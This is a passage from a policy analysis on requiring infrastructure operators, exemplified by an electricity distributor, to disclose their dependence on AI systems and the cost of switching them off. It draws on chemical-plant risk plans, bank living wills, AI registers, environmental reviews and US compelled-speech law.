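Plant accidents have become rarer without full publication of worst-case details. *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026) quotes EPA's count of 147 accidents at 12,396 plants in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 plants in 2023, a fall of about 40 percent per plant. Chernila and Pacenza argue that accidents are still too common to justify weaker rules. The figures can't show whether accidents would have fallen further if the worst-case details had been online.

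Some of the benefit probably came from having to write the plans. Beierle reports that water treatment works were moving away from chlorine gas, which many people attributed to companies wanting to avoid the reporting duty. In a survey of 434 firms subject to a similar planning duty, 70 percent said that writing the plan had shown them ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. By contrast, when EPA published existing compliance records for about 625 industrial sites, it saw little improvement, perhaps because the managers learned nothing new. This suggests that a confidential dependence disclosure would give the operator much of the benefit but wouldn't help the patient with the breathing machine.

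There is little evidence about the security risks of publication. In a rule it proposed in February 2026, EPA cited a study that found no terrorist attack on North American process industries since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. The agency also knew of no new data linking publication to crime. This is some reassurance about publishing the less sensitive parts of the plans. But it provides little insight into what would happen if all the worst-case details were online, because the government has never posted a complete, searchable set.

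Without better evidence, EPA has repeatedly changed its policy. In 2017 it required plants to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked. It dropped the requirement in 2019 over security concerns, then restored it in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. It also launched an online tool, which EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* describes as covering accident histories and emergency response, but removed it in April 2025. The February 2026 proposal would put the tool into the regulations, but without its map and with searches limited to county or facility name. It was still a proposal in August, according to *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane.

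Chernila and Pacenza note that the plan for a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, was not available online when the refinery exploded in March 2026. In principle, residents could have gone to a reading room or their local emergency planning committee. But the EPA lists about a third of those committees as inactive or of unknown status, so a rule that relies on local bodies to pass on information has to include a check that they exist.

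### What banks publish about their own failure

Large banks in the United States already publish summaries of confidential plans. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required them to write resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how to wind up a bank if it fails. The Federal Register's *Guidance for Resolution Plan Submissions of Domestic Triennial Full Filers* (2023) describes plans with a confidential section for supervisory and proprietary information and a public section that regulators post online. The Federal Reserve (2025) and another regulator released the public sections for eight domestic and 56 foreign banks in August 2025.

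American Banker's *Regulators Publish Public Living Wills for Nonbank SIFIs, Smaller Banks* found that the public sections included details of the companies' finances and legal structure, along with an overview of plans that can run to thousands of pages. Critics wanted much more. The Nation's *Banks Release Weak Living Wills* reported doubts that a bank would ever write a clear plan, since it would rather have a bailout. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' Rebuke of Living Wills Proves Dodd-Frank Is Working*, argued that taxpayers who had paid for the bailouts had a right to see whether banks were becoming healthier.

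GAO, the audit office of Congress, also found that regulators kept their assessments of banks' plans confidential, which could undermine public confidence and left banks without information they could use to improve the plans. An authority could avoid this with dependence disclosures by publishing its assessment of each one, including how many fields the operator left blank. Readers would then know that the distributor had no switchover price, without seeing any supplier's terms.

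The banks also provide a rough test of the argument about candor. FindKnowDo's *OCC Comptroller Criticizes FDIC's Bank Resolution Plans* reports that the US Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, complained that a related set of required plans did not help when Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic Bank collapsed in 2023. If the complaint is right, confidentiality was not enough to make those plans useful.

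### Legal protection for volunteered information

If the distributor were American, it could volunteer its disclosure to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects non-public information about the security of infrastructure, including plans for recovery and continuity, if the operator submits it with a written request for protection. The department can't release the information under the Freedom of Information Act, and state and local governments that receive it can't release it under their own disclosure laws. If the operator submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the operator's consent. As Beierle summarized the debate at the time, the reasoning was that companies would tell the government more if it kept their information private.

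The Act protects only information that operators submit voluntarily. If Congress required operators to file disclosures with the department, the Act probably wouldn't cover those filings. Congress would need to write a new exemption, like the one the AI Kill Switch Act would give developers.

The protection also covers only the submission, not the underlying facts. A journalist who learned from a contractor that the distributor has only five crews could still publish that. Officials can generally use a voluntary disclosure only for the Act's purposes, such as warnings and recovery, so a state regulator that wanted to penalize a weak fallback might have to demand the same facts again under its own powers.

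### Ways to publish part of a disclosure

The simplest design is a public summary with a confidential annex, but it loses most of its value if the operator chooses what goes in the summary. Chemical plants wrote their own public executive summaries, and EPA and the Department of Justice found that some included all of the worst-case data and others almost none. In 2003 EPA proposed removing the worst-case data from every summary, according to ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* (2003). A disclosure rule should therefore specify what the summary must contain. The public still couldn't compare the summary with the annex, so the authority would have to confirm that they match.

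Publishing costs in bands hides the exact figures, but it can also hide large increases. If the bands were $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million, the distributor's cost for a 30-day stop with one storm would stay in the same band after five years without practice, even though it would rise from $14.9 million to $26.3 million. The operator could be required to add a note whenever a figure has risen by more than 25% since the first disclosure.

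Sector totals show how much a region depends on one model without identifying the weakest operator. For the three neighboring distributors, the authority could publish the average combined cost of a 30-day stop that affects them all, which is $28.5 million. Customers couldn't tell from this total whether their own distributor is the weak one, though, and each distributor could subtract its own $9.5 million to find the combined cost for the other two. If only two companies contributed, each would learn the other's exact figure.

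Delayed release works for weaknesses that someone can fix. The distributor could withhold the details of a failed drill until it had corrected the problem, for up to a year. During that time, customers would be relying on a fallback that the distributor knew was faulty. Delay does not help with lasting weaknesses, such as a network with few alternative routes, because an attacker could exploit them just as well a year later.

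An agency could give vetted researchers details that it withholds from the public. The chemical rule allows EPA to give qualified researchers the worst-case data, and *Disproportionate Environmental Risks* used nationwide data from the risk management plans to examine who lives near the plants. Researchers could look for shared suppliers or implausible estimates across hundreds of disclosures. But they might not be allowed to name the operators they worried about, and the agency could deny access to its critics.

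### Sorting the fields

A field belongs in the public version if people outside the operator could act on it and an attacker would gain little. Hardly any customer would do anything differently if the operator published the number of crews. If publishing it raised the yearly chance of a $12 million attack by one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $12,000 a year. Nobody can measure that probability, so this calculation is only a way to organize the judgment. Publishing the 12-hour wait is far more useful, because 108 people with medical equipment could run out of battery power in a severe storm, and a warning would give them a reason to get a bigger battery.

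In the table below, "restricted" information goes to the authority and to named recipients who need it, such as emergency services, neighboring operators and vetted researchers. "Secret" information goes only to the authority.

| Field | Public | Restricted or secret | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and people served | Restoring power after faults; 500,000 customers, 900 with medical equipment | Restricted: the 900 addresses | Customers need to know that a stop would affect them, but the addresses are private |
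| Role of the AI | Operates switches without prior approval | Nothing | It doesn't show where to strike |
| Supplier chain | Nothing, unless the supplier has already announced it | Restricted: Supplier A, version 4.2, Cloud B | Neighbors need it to find overlaps, but attackers could find the cloud that most operators share |
| Fallback and its capacity | Hand switching; waits of about an hour, or up to 12 hours in a severe storm | Restricted: five crews, 90 minutes per fault | An attacker could calculate how many faults would overwhelm the crews |
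| Maximum tolerable outage | Four hours | Nothing | It describes customers' batteries and not the distributor's defenses |
| Time to revert | Within the four-hour limit | Restricted: 90 minutes, or three hours at night | The exact times show when the response is slowest |
| Trained staff available | Above the minimum | Secret: 26 people, their names and retirement dates | Someone could threaten or recruit a few key people |
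| Last drill | May 2026, on a weekday afternoon; none at night or in a storm | Restricted until fixed, for up to a year: what went wrong | Public pressure could lead to a better drill |
| Switch-off cost by duration | Bands, with and without a storm | Restricted: exact figures | Customers can compare a band with the price of a better fallback |
| Switchover time and cost | About 12 months | Secret: $2.0 million, and any quotes | Supplier A could use the cost to raise its price |
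| Shared dependence | A regional total from the authority | Restricted: which operators share which suppliers | The full list would show attackers where one failure does the most damage |
| Assumptions | Frequency of storms; value of undelivered electricity | Secret: spare capacity on each line | Outsiders can check the public ones, but line data shows which lines matter most |
| Events that force an update | The types of event, and the date of the last update | Restricted: exact staffing thresholds | Readers can tell whether the disclosure is current |

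The entry on the last drill is the hardest to classify as public or restricted. An attacker would learn from it that the distributor has never tested its fallback at night. On balance it should still be public, because the distributor can remove the weakness by holding a night drill and is more likely to do so if customers know. If the authority believes the fallback would actually fail at night, it should restrict the entry until the distributor has fixed the problem.

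Scattering the public summaries across hundreds of operators' websites would provide little protection. In 2000 the agencies were somewhat reassured by the effort and know-how needed to assemble worst-case data from public sources, but AI tools have made this work much easier. An authority should therefore assume that someone will collect every summary into one searchable file, and decide on that basis which fields are safe to publish.

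The distributor's public summary might then read:

> An AI system restores power automatically after many faults. If it stopped, staff would operate the switches by hand. Customers who now get power back in minutes would usually wait about an hour, and some could wait 12 hours in a severe storm. Anyone using medical equipment at home should plan for that wait. Staff last practiced this manual switching on a weekday afternoon in May 2026, and have never practiced it at night or in a storm. A 30-day stop would cost $1 million to $10 million without a severe storm, and $10 million to $100 million with one. Replacing the system would take about 12 months.

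The retired controller couldn't tell from this summary that the switching staff also repair the lines. So that someone can still catch this, the authority could let the staff's union read the restricted version, since its members already know how many crews there are.

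## Whether a duty to publish before deployment can be enforced

The distributor should preferably write its public summary while its crews still switch by hand every day, but no major law requires this yet. Evidence on whether operators would comply therefore has to come from similar duties, such as publishing audits of hiring software, listing the AI that government departments use, and studying a project's environmental effects before approving it.

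### How people have responded to similar duties

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use AI to screen job applicants have had to publish a yearly audit of the software for race and sex bias. About five months after the rule took effect, 155 students checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must also give applicants.

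The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The rule covers software that replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it, and each employer decides whether its own software meets that definition. An employer without an audit may be ignoring the rule or may have nothing to audit, and outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that ran until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had audits among them. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers had also replaced old audits with new ones, so nobody could compare the two.

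New York City did little to find violations of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a state audit of the city agency in charge. The agency reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also found that 75 percent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. An employer that ignored the law had little reason to fear its fines of up to $1,500 a day.

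US federal agencies have had to list their own uses of AI since 2020. GAO found that five of 20 agencies gave complete information for 2022. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 lists. But more than 85 percent of the "high-impact" uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risk.

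A White House budget office (OMB) memo set minimum safeguards for high-impact AI uses, and agencies had to meet them by April 3, 2026 or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 uses in operation. It also retired four others or moved them back to "pre-deployment", which exempted them. The Department of Energy relabeled two uses as not high-impact, and at least five departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had published no update.

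Some of the relabeling was probably correct, since the Energy Department's two entries were versions of Microsoft's general-purpose assistant Copilot. But agencies decide for themselves whether their uses are high-impact. A use qualifies only if the AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies exempted 110 uses that would normally have qualified, many because the AI was not considered the principal basis.

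Britain has increased disclosure of algorithmic tools that affect the public without penalising government bodies that fail to publish records of them. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found fewer than ten registrations in 2022, when the scheme was voluntary. Publication became mandatory for central government in February 2024, and Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months.

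The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met this target and had published 125 records by April 2026. The target did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments, and nobody outside government knows how many tools the departments failed to identify.

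Making publication mandatory didn't ensure transparency in Australia, where most federal agencies had to publish a statement on their use of AI by February 2025. Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025), in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, checked 224 agencies about six months later. They easily found 29 statements, and a deeper search turned up 101. Their later report listed 30 bodies that had no statement but might have been covered, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The agency running the policy considered all 30 exempt so, as in New York, a missing statement didn't prove that a body had failed to comply.

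China's rule has the clearest consequence. A company can't launch a public-facing AI service until it has filed details of the algorithm with the regulator, and some app stores ask for the filing number before they list a new app. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations by November 2025. They doubt that officials can verify everything companies submit. The public sees only a few fields, such as the algorithm's name and purpose. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody has published the number of services that should have filed.

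### Environmental reviews, which do hold up projects

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. Most reviews are short. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), the law applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year. At least 95 percent fall into categories that agencies have already found normally harmless, and 1 percent or less need a full environmental impact statement.

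The law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action," in the Supreme Court's words, so the agency doesn't have to choose the greenest option. But if an agency skips the review or does it badly, opponents can sue, and courts ordinarily cancel the approval. A developer who starts building without an adequate study therefore risks losing the approval.

NEPA lawsuits are rare overall. Ruple and Race's *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* found that opponents challenged one in 450 decisions over 13 years. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found that agencies won about 80 percent of the challenges that reached appeals courts. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) warns that the institute's litigation data may overrepresent some kinds of cases.

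Large projects face a much higher risk of being sued. *Environmental Litigation on Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* examined 355 of the largest projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018. Of those that needed a full impact statement, 28 percent faced a lawsuit before development, and nearly nine in ten of those lawsuits included a NEPA claim. Agencies seem to respond to this risk. Ruple and Race found that the longer an agency spent preparing a statement, the less likely it was to be challenged.

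The threat that a court will cancel an approval has weakened recently. In *Seven County*, a May 2025 case about a proposed Utah railway, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that, under the ruling, a court that sends a flawed environmental review back to the agency doesn't always have to cancel the approval in the meantime. O’Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reported that courts were giving agencies more deference.

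Some reformers would go further and let every project continue while the agency corrects its review. Participants at a policy roundtable argued that courts could then no longer hold agencies to account, according to Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA litigation doom loop*. The equivalent for a dependence disclosure would be a rule that let the distributor run its AI system for 180 days while it completed the missing parts of the disclosure, and some of its crews might have left by then.

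### What separates the duties people obeyed

| Duty | Who decides whether it applies | What happens without a filing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | The employer | Usually nothing; a fine is possible | 18 audits from 391 employers |
| US federal AI lists | Each agency | Since April 2026, high-impact uses without safeguards should stop | Many uses listed, but most high-impact entries incomplete |
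| UK records | Each department, with a central target | Nothing | Departments met their 2025 target |
| Australian statements | A central agency, without a clear public list | Nothing | 29 of 224 easy to find |
| China's algorithm filings | The regulator | The service can't launch | 5,822 entries |
| NEPA reviews | The agency, subject to the courts | A court can cancel the approval | Routine before projects start |

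Fines explain little of the difference in compliance, since New York had them and Britain didn't. People complied when they had to file to get something they wanted, such as a launch or a permit, or when a central team followed up on a known list of tools before a deadline. Compliance was worst where organizations decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them. These duties differ in many other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove what caused compliance. The British result also may not apply to private utilities, because British departments answer to the government that set their target and utilities don't.

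Unlike in hiring, an authority overseeing infrastructure already knows who runs the power lines and water works, so it can send each operator a list of essential functions and require a signed answer for each, even if it is "no AI used". This would remove the null-compliance problem, because a missing answer would be a violation and a wrong one would be a false statement. New York City could have used such a system for its own departments. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, three years after a critical audit, the city still relied on agencies to report their own AI tools and had no complete inventory.

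### No clear moment of deployment

A duty to publish before deployment needs a deployment date, and many AI systems don't have one. A pilot in one district spreads to the whole network, a supplier replaces the model overnight, or a routine update adds an AI feature the operator didn't request. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of federal AI uses with a known status were still pilots or at an earlier stage. An operator that wanted to avoid the duty could call its system a pilot for years.

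The rule can avoid this by naming specific events instead of relying on the word "deployment". The distributor would have to file before the AI system's commands could reach any switch that supplies customers, or before controllers began acting on its forecasts, even in a trial on one street. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, made a similar point about the federal test, telling FedScoop that it is much easier to judge whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis.

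Disclosures of later changes need deadlines too. UK bodies must update a record when a pilot goes into full production or the process around the tool changes, but each body decides which changes are big enough to require an update. China gives companies ten working days to report any change to what they filed. An infrastructure rule could require a new disclosure before the AI system moves from advising to acting, or before the operator removes part of the fallback. A one-line notice would be enough for a new model version that performs as well as the old one when tested on last year's faults.

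The distributor can't report a hidden AI feature before it knows about it. Its contracts can require suppliers to deliver new AI features switched off, and the rule can give the distributor 30 days from discovery to report any that arrive switched on.

A duty to publish before deployment has no clear trigger when controllers gradually stop checking the AI system's recommendations, because the system's role changes without anyone deciding to change it. An authority could require an updated disclosure after any three months in which staff rejected fewer than one recommendation in 200. Very good systems would often trigger this requirement, but staff lose practice with those systems too.

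### A forecast that nobody can prove false

A rule that punished wrong forecasts would be almost impossible to apply. The distributor's $6.5 million forecast for a 30-day stop is an average, so a real stop could cost $2.9 million or $14.9 million without proving the forecast wrong. Most operators will never have a 30-day stop to compare with their forecast.

An authority can check the inputs to a forecast, such as staff numbers and drill results, rather than the forecast itself. American courts review environmental forecasts in much the same way. They consider whether the agency looked at the relevant factors and explained its reasoning, but don't substitute their own prediction.

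Checking the method may lead operators to produce paperwork that meets the formal requirements but contains no useful information. Gerchick and colleagues found New York audits that lacked demographic data or used statistics that didn't match how employers used the tools. The Australian researchers recommended rewriting their government's standard so that agencies couldn't comply in form alone. A drill is harder to fake than a description of a method, which is a good reason to center any inspection on a drill.

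An authority can also test many operators' forecasts together. If 100 operators each give a range for their night-time reversion and expect it to hold nine times in ten, about ten should fall outside their range in unannounced tests. If 35 do, the ranges are too narrow across the sector, even though the authority can't show that any single operator forecast badly. The objection therefore holds for individual forecasts but doesn't defeat the duty.

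### Reasons to misstate the cost

Before deployment, the distributor gains from understating the switch-off cost, because a low figure makes the AI system look easy to approve and the company cheap to insure. Once the system is running, the company gains from overstating the cost, because a high figure discourages anyone from ordering a stop. If a fault could cause $100 million of harm, reporting the $14.9 million storm cost as the average, instead of the actual $6.5 million, would raise the chance of harm that justifies a stop from 6.5 percent to 14.9 percent.

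Requiring one signed figure for every purpose sets these incentives against each other. The distributor would have to give the same number to the safety authority, its insurer and the regulator that sets its prices. That prevents the easiest form of misstatement, which is giving each of them a different number, but an operator could still file a low figure to win approval and raise it a year later. The authority should keep every version and require the operator to name the input that changed. If the distributor attributes an increase to slower crews, its drill records should confirm it.

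Penalties should apply only to statements that the signatory knew were false. If honest errors were punishable, operators would protect themselves by reporting ranges too wide to be useful. The quality of inspection matters more than the size of the fine in deterring deliberate lies. Suppose the distributor saves $180,000 a year by skipping practice and reporting that it took place. If the authority inspects one disclosure in ten and always catches the lie, a fine above $1.8 million makes lying unprofitable. If inspectors catch only one in 17 of the lies in the disclosures they inspect, roughly New York's record with hiring audits, the fine would have to exceed $30.6 million.

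Some critics doubt that anyone should have the power to order these shutdowns. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Disclosures would help answer the last two questions by showing which functions would stop and what the consequences would be. They can't determine who should decide, but operators would need the same information if a supplier failed and no government was involved.

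### Too few people to write and check disclosures

A water company with six employees can't fill in the distributor's 13 fields, and a regulator without engineers can't check them. New York's agency had access to the city's technology office and a workbook for reviewing audits, but the state auditors found that it used neither.

Environmental review shows how to keep most filings short. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, examined about 31,500 energy-related reviews and found that 91 percent were of the lightest kind, which takes days or weeks. Solar projects with more generating capacity were more likely to get a longer review. A disclosure rule could similarly require a one-page form from everyone and a full filing only where many people, or a few very vulnerable ones, would suffer if the AI system stopped. A revenue threshold would miss a tiny water company that supplies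 a dialysis clinic.

Even the short form has to name the model and the supplier. Two hundred utilities with 5,000 customers each might all fall below the threshold, but if they rented the same model, an order to stop it would affect a million customers, twice as many as the distributor serves.

NEPA also lets an agency study a whole program once and then add a shorter review for each site. Zapatka and Landau found that the site reviews were faster than full ones, though they didn't count the time spent on the original study. Agencies used a program-wide study or a shorter site review in only about 12 percent of the longer reviews of low-carbon energy and electricity projects. For AI, a trade association could describe a widely sold product once, and each utility would add information about its own fallback, staff and drill results.

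Thresholds and templates solve most of the problem for operators, but regulators still need staff to check the disclosures. If 50 full disclosures a year each take five days to check, the total is 250 working days, slightly more than one full-time engineer can cover. A national authority can afford this, but only if someone budgets for it before the first disclosures arrive.

### Suppliers in other countries

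New York's rule applies to employers and not to the companies that make their hiring software, partly because the city can't regulate companies based elsewhere. As a result, employers and their auditors usually lacked access to the training data and internal workings that a proper audit needs. A European water company could have the same difficulty with an American or Chinese supplier.

A dependence disclosure needs much less from the supplier than a bias audit does. In the distributor's case, about ten of the 13 fields describe its own staff, customers and equipment. The distributor needs outside help mainly with the supplier chain, shared dependence and the cost of switching to another system. As a condition of purchase, it can require the supplier to provide those facts and to give notice before the model or cloud changes.

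A small company can't impose such terms on a large supplier. If the authority writes one standard clause for the whole sector, a supplier that refuses it loses every customer in the sector. An operator that has already signed a contract may have to wait until renewal to add the clause. Until then, the operator should enter "unknown", and the authority should assume that the AI system and its fallback share a cloud. The operator's dependence would then be graded "high", which gives the operator a reason to keep asking the supplier.

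This reply is convincing for a large market with several competing suppliers. It's weaker for a small country whose utilities all want the same product, because the supplier may prefer to leave.

### Compelled speech in American courts

When an American law makes a company publish information, the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests that a court might use:

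- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome.

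The main AI case so far concerns a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and on March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law. In the passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Bernal reasoned that the summaries probably count as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. xAI also argued that the law would expose trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that this argument failed because the company hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough.

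California's win was narrow. Bernal used the *Central Hudson* test instead of the lenient one, and wrote that xAI could still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits." xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy's guide to the case, said in July that an opinion was expected later in the year.

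The Ninth Circuit upheld a required notice about cell phone radiation in 2019. But in 2024 it blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a rule requiring online services to assess the risks their products posed to children, because companies would have had to give opinions on what was harmful. Those assessments were confidential, so an operator could probably challenge a duty to file a confidential report as well as a duty to publish one.

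Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts and avoid judgments. The date of the distributor's last drill and the number of its trained staff are facts. A statement that its dependence is "high" is closer to a judgment, and the switch-off cost falls somewhere between. The authority can reduce this problem by collecting the inputs, calculating the cost and the dependence grade itself, and publishing them in its own name, so that the company can't object that it was forced to state them.

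A disclosure rule could be harder to defend here than in the xAI case, because people can choose another AI model but a household usually can't choose another electricity distributor. A court might therefore doubt that the information helps customers decide what to buy. The state could answer that customers use it to decide whether to buy a battery or a generator. Many American waterworks and some electric utilities belong to cities, which probably couldn't raise a First Amendment objection against their own state. The objection is therefore a reason to draft the rule carefully, and the Ninth Circuit's decision could make the objection stronger or weaker.

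### When waiting does the harm

An AI system that is safer than its fallback does no good while it waits for approval. If the distributor's system were ready to use and the authority took 30 days to read the disclosure, customers and the company would lose $6.3 million on average. This is the cost of a 30-day stop minus the $200,000 for reverting to manual switching, which crews would already be doing. A two-year review, which NEPA allows for a full impact statement, would be far too long for a system that reconnects people in two minutes instead of an hour.

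The loss occurs only if everything else is ready before the disclosure. The distributor can write the disclosure during the four months of testing, when it has to time its crews anyway. The authority could then check that every field is filled in, and the distributor could deploy the system if it heard nothing within ten working days. A deadline without this automatic consent might not help. The Congressional Research Service reports that when a mining company asked a court in 2024 to enforce NEPA's two-year limit, the judge ruled the request premature.

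Emergencies justify a faster process. Suppose a storm is approaching, illness is keeping half the distributor's crews at home, and the AI system has just passed its tests. The distributor should be able to switch the system on that day with a one-page notice, then file the full disclosure within 30 days. Until it has filed the disclosure, it shouldn't dismiss any crews or scrap any hand-operated switches.

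Exemptions can become routine. Federal agencies could ask for waivers from the April 2026 deadline, but FedScoop found hardly any in use, perhaps because relabeling a system was easier. An emergency exemption should therefore expire automatically, and the operator should have to file to renew it. With those limits, this objection is a much stronger argument against a slow approval process than against a duty to file.

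### Which levers act in time

| Lever | When it acts | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating license | Before use | The AI system can't control a listed function until the operator files | Withholding permission also hurts customers |
| Market access | Before sale | The supplier can't sell the product without giving buyers the facts they need | It doesn't reach the operator's staff or fallback |
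| Purchasing | Before the contract | Public bodies buy only on terms that require disclosure | It misses private buyers and existing contracts |
| Utility rate approval | Before use if the regulator approves spending in advance; otherwise afterwards | Customers don't pay for the AI system until the operator files | It doesn't cover banks or most hospitals |
| Insurance | When the policy starts or renews | The insurer charges more for an untested fallback | The insurer may not cover customers' losses |
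| Fines | Afterwards | The operator pays for not filing, or for lying | Someone has to discover the violation |

A license condition is much stronger than a typical fine. Each day the distributor waits to use its AI system, it spends $70,000 more than it needs to on staff and power, about 47 times New York's maximum daily fine for one violation. It bears this cost even if no inspector finds a violation. But customers lose another $140,000 a day on average from slower repairs, so withholding permission over a minor gap in the disclosure would hurt the public twice as much as the company. The authority should use the condition to get a complete disclosure, not to dispute every estimate.

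The authority also has less power to enforce the duty after the system is in use. Once the distributor's crews have left, the authority can hardly threaten to switch off the AI system over a missed disclosure update, because switching it off would do more harm than the violation seems to justify. An operator that depends heavily on its AI system can therefore ignore a later demand more safely than one that doesn't. This is probably the best enforcement argument for requiring the first disclosure before use.

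Rate approval is a more promising way to enforce updates to the disclosure. A regulator that sets a utility's prices can refuse to let the company charge customers for the AI system until the disclosure is current. The system keeps running in the meantime, so the penalty falls on shareholders rather than on people waiting for power. The regulator can also let the company recover the cost of monthly call-outs and yearly drills, which gives managers a reason to report that the fallback needs money.

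Insurance can support these rules but can't replace them. Customers bear most of the cost of a long stop, and an insurer that covers only the distributor's losses has no reason to consider the customers' losses.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a measure that would work at both times. AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators would file plans for specified emergencies with a public authority. Some would also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Nobody has tried this for AI. The distributor, for example, might deposit $1 million and forfeit it if its crews couldn't take over within the three hours it had promised. A city-owned water company would be risking its residents' money, so the authority might do better to withhold grants from public operators until their crews pass the test.
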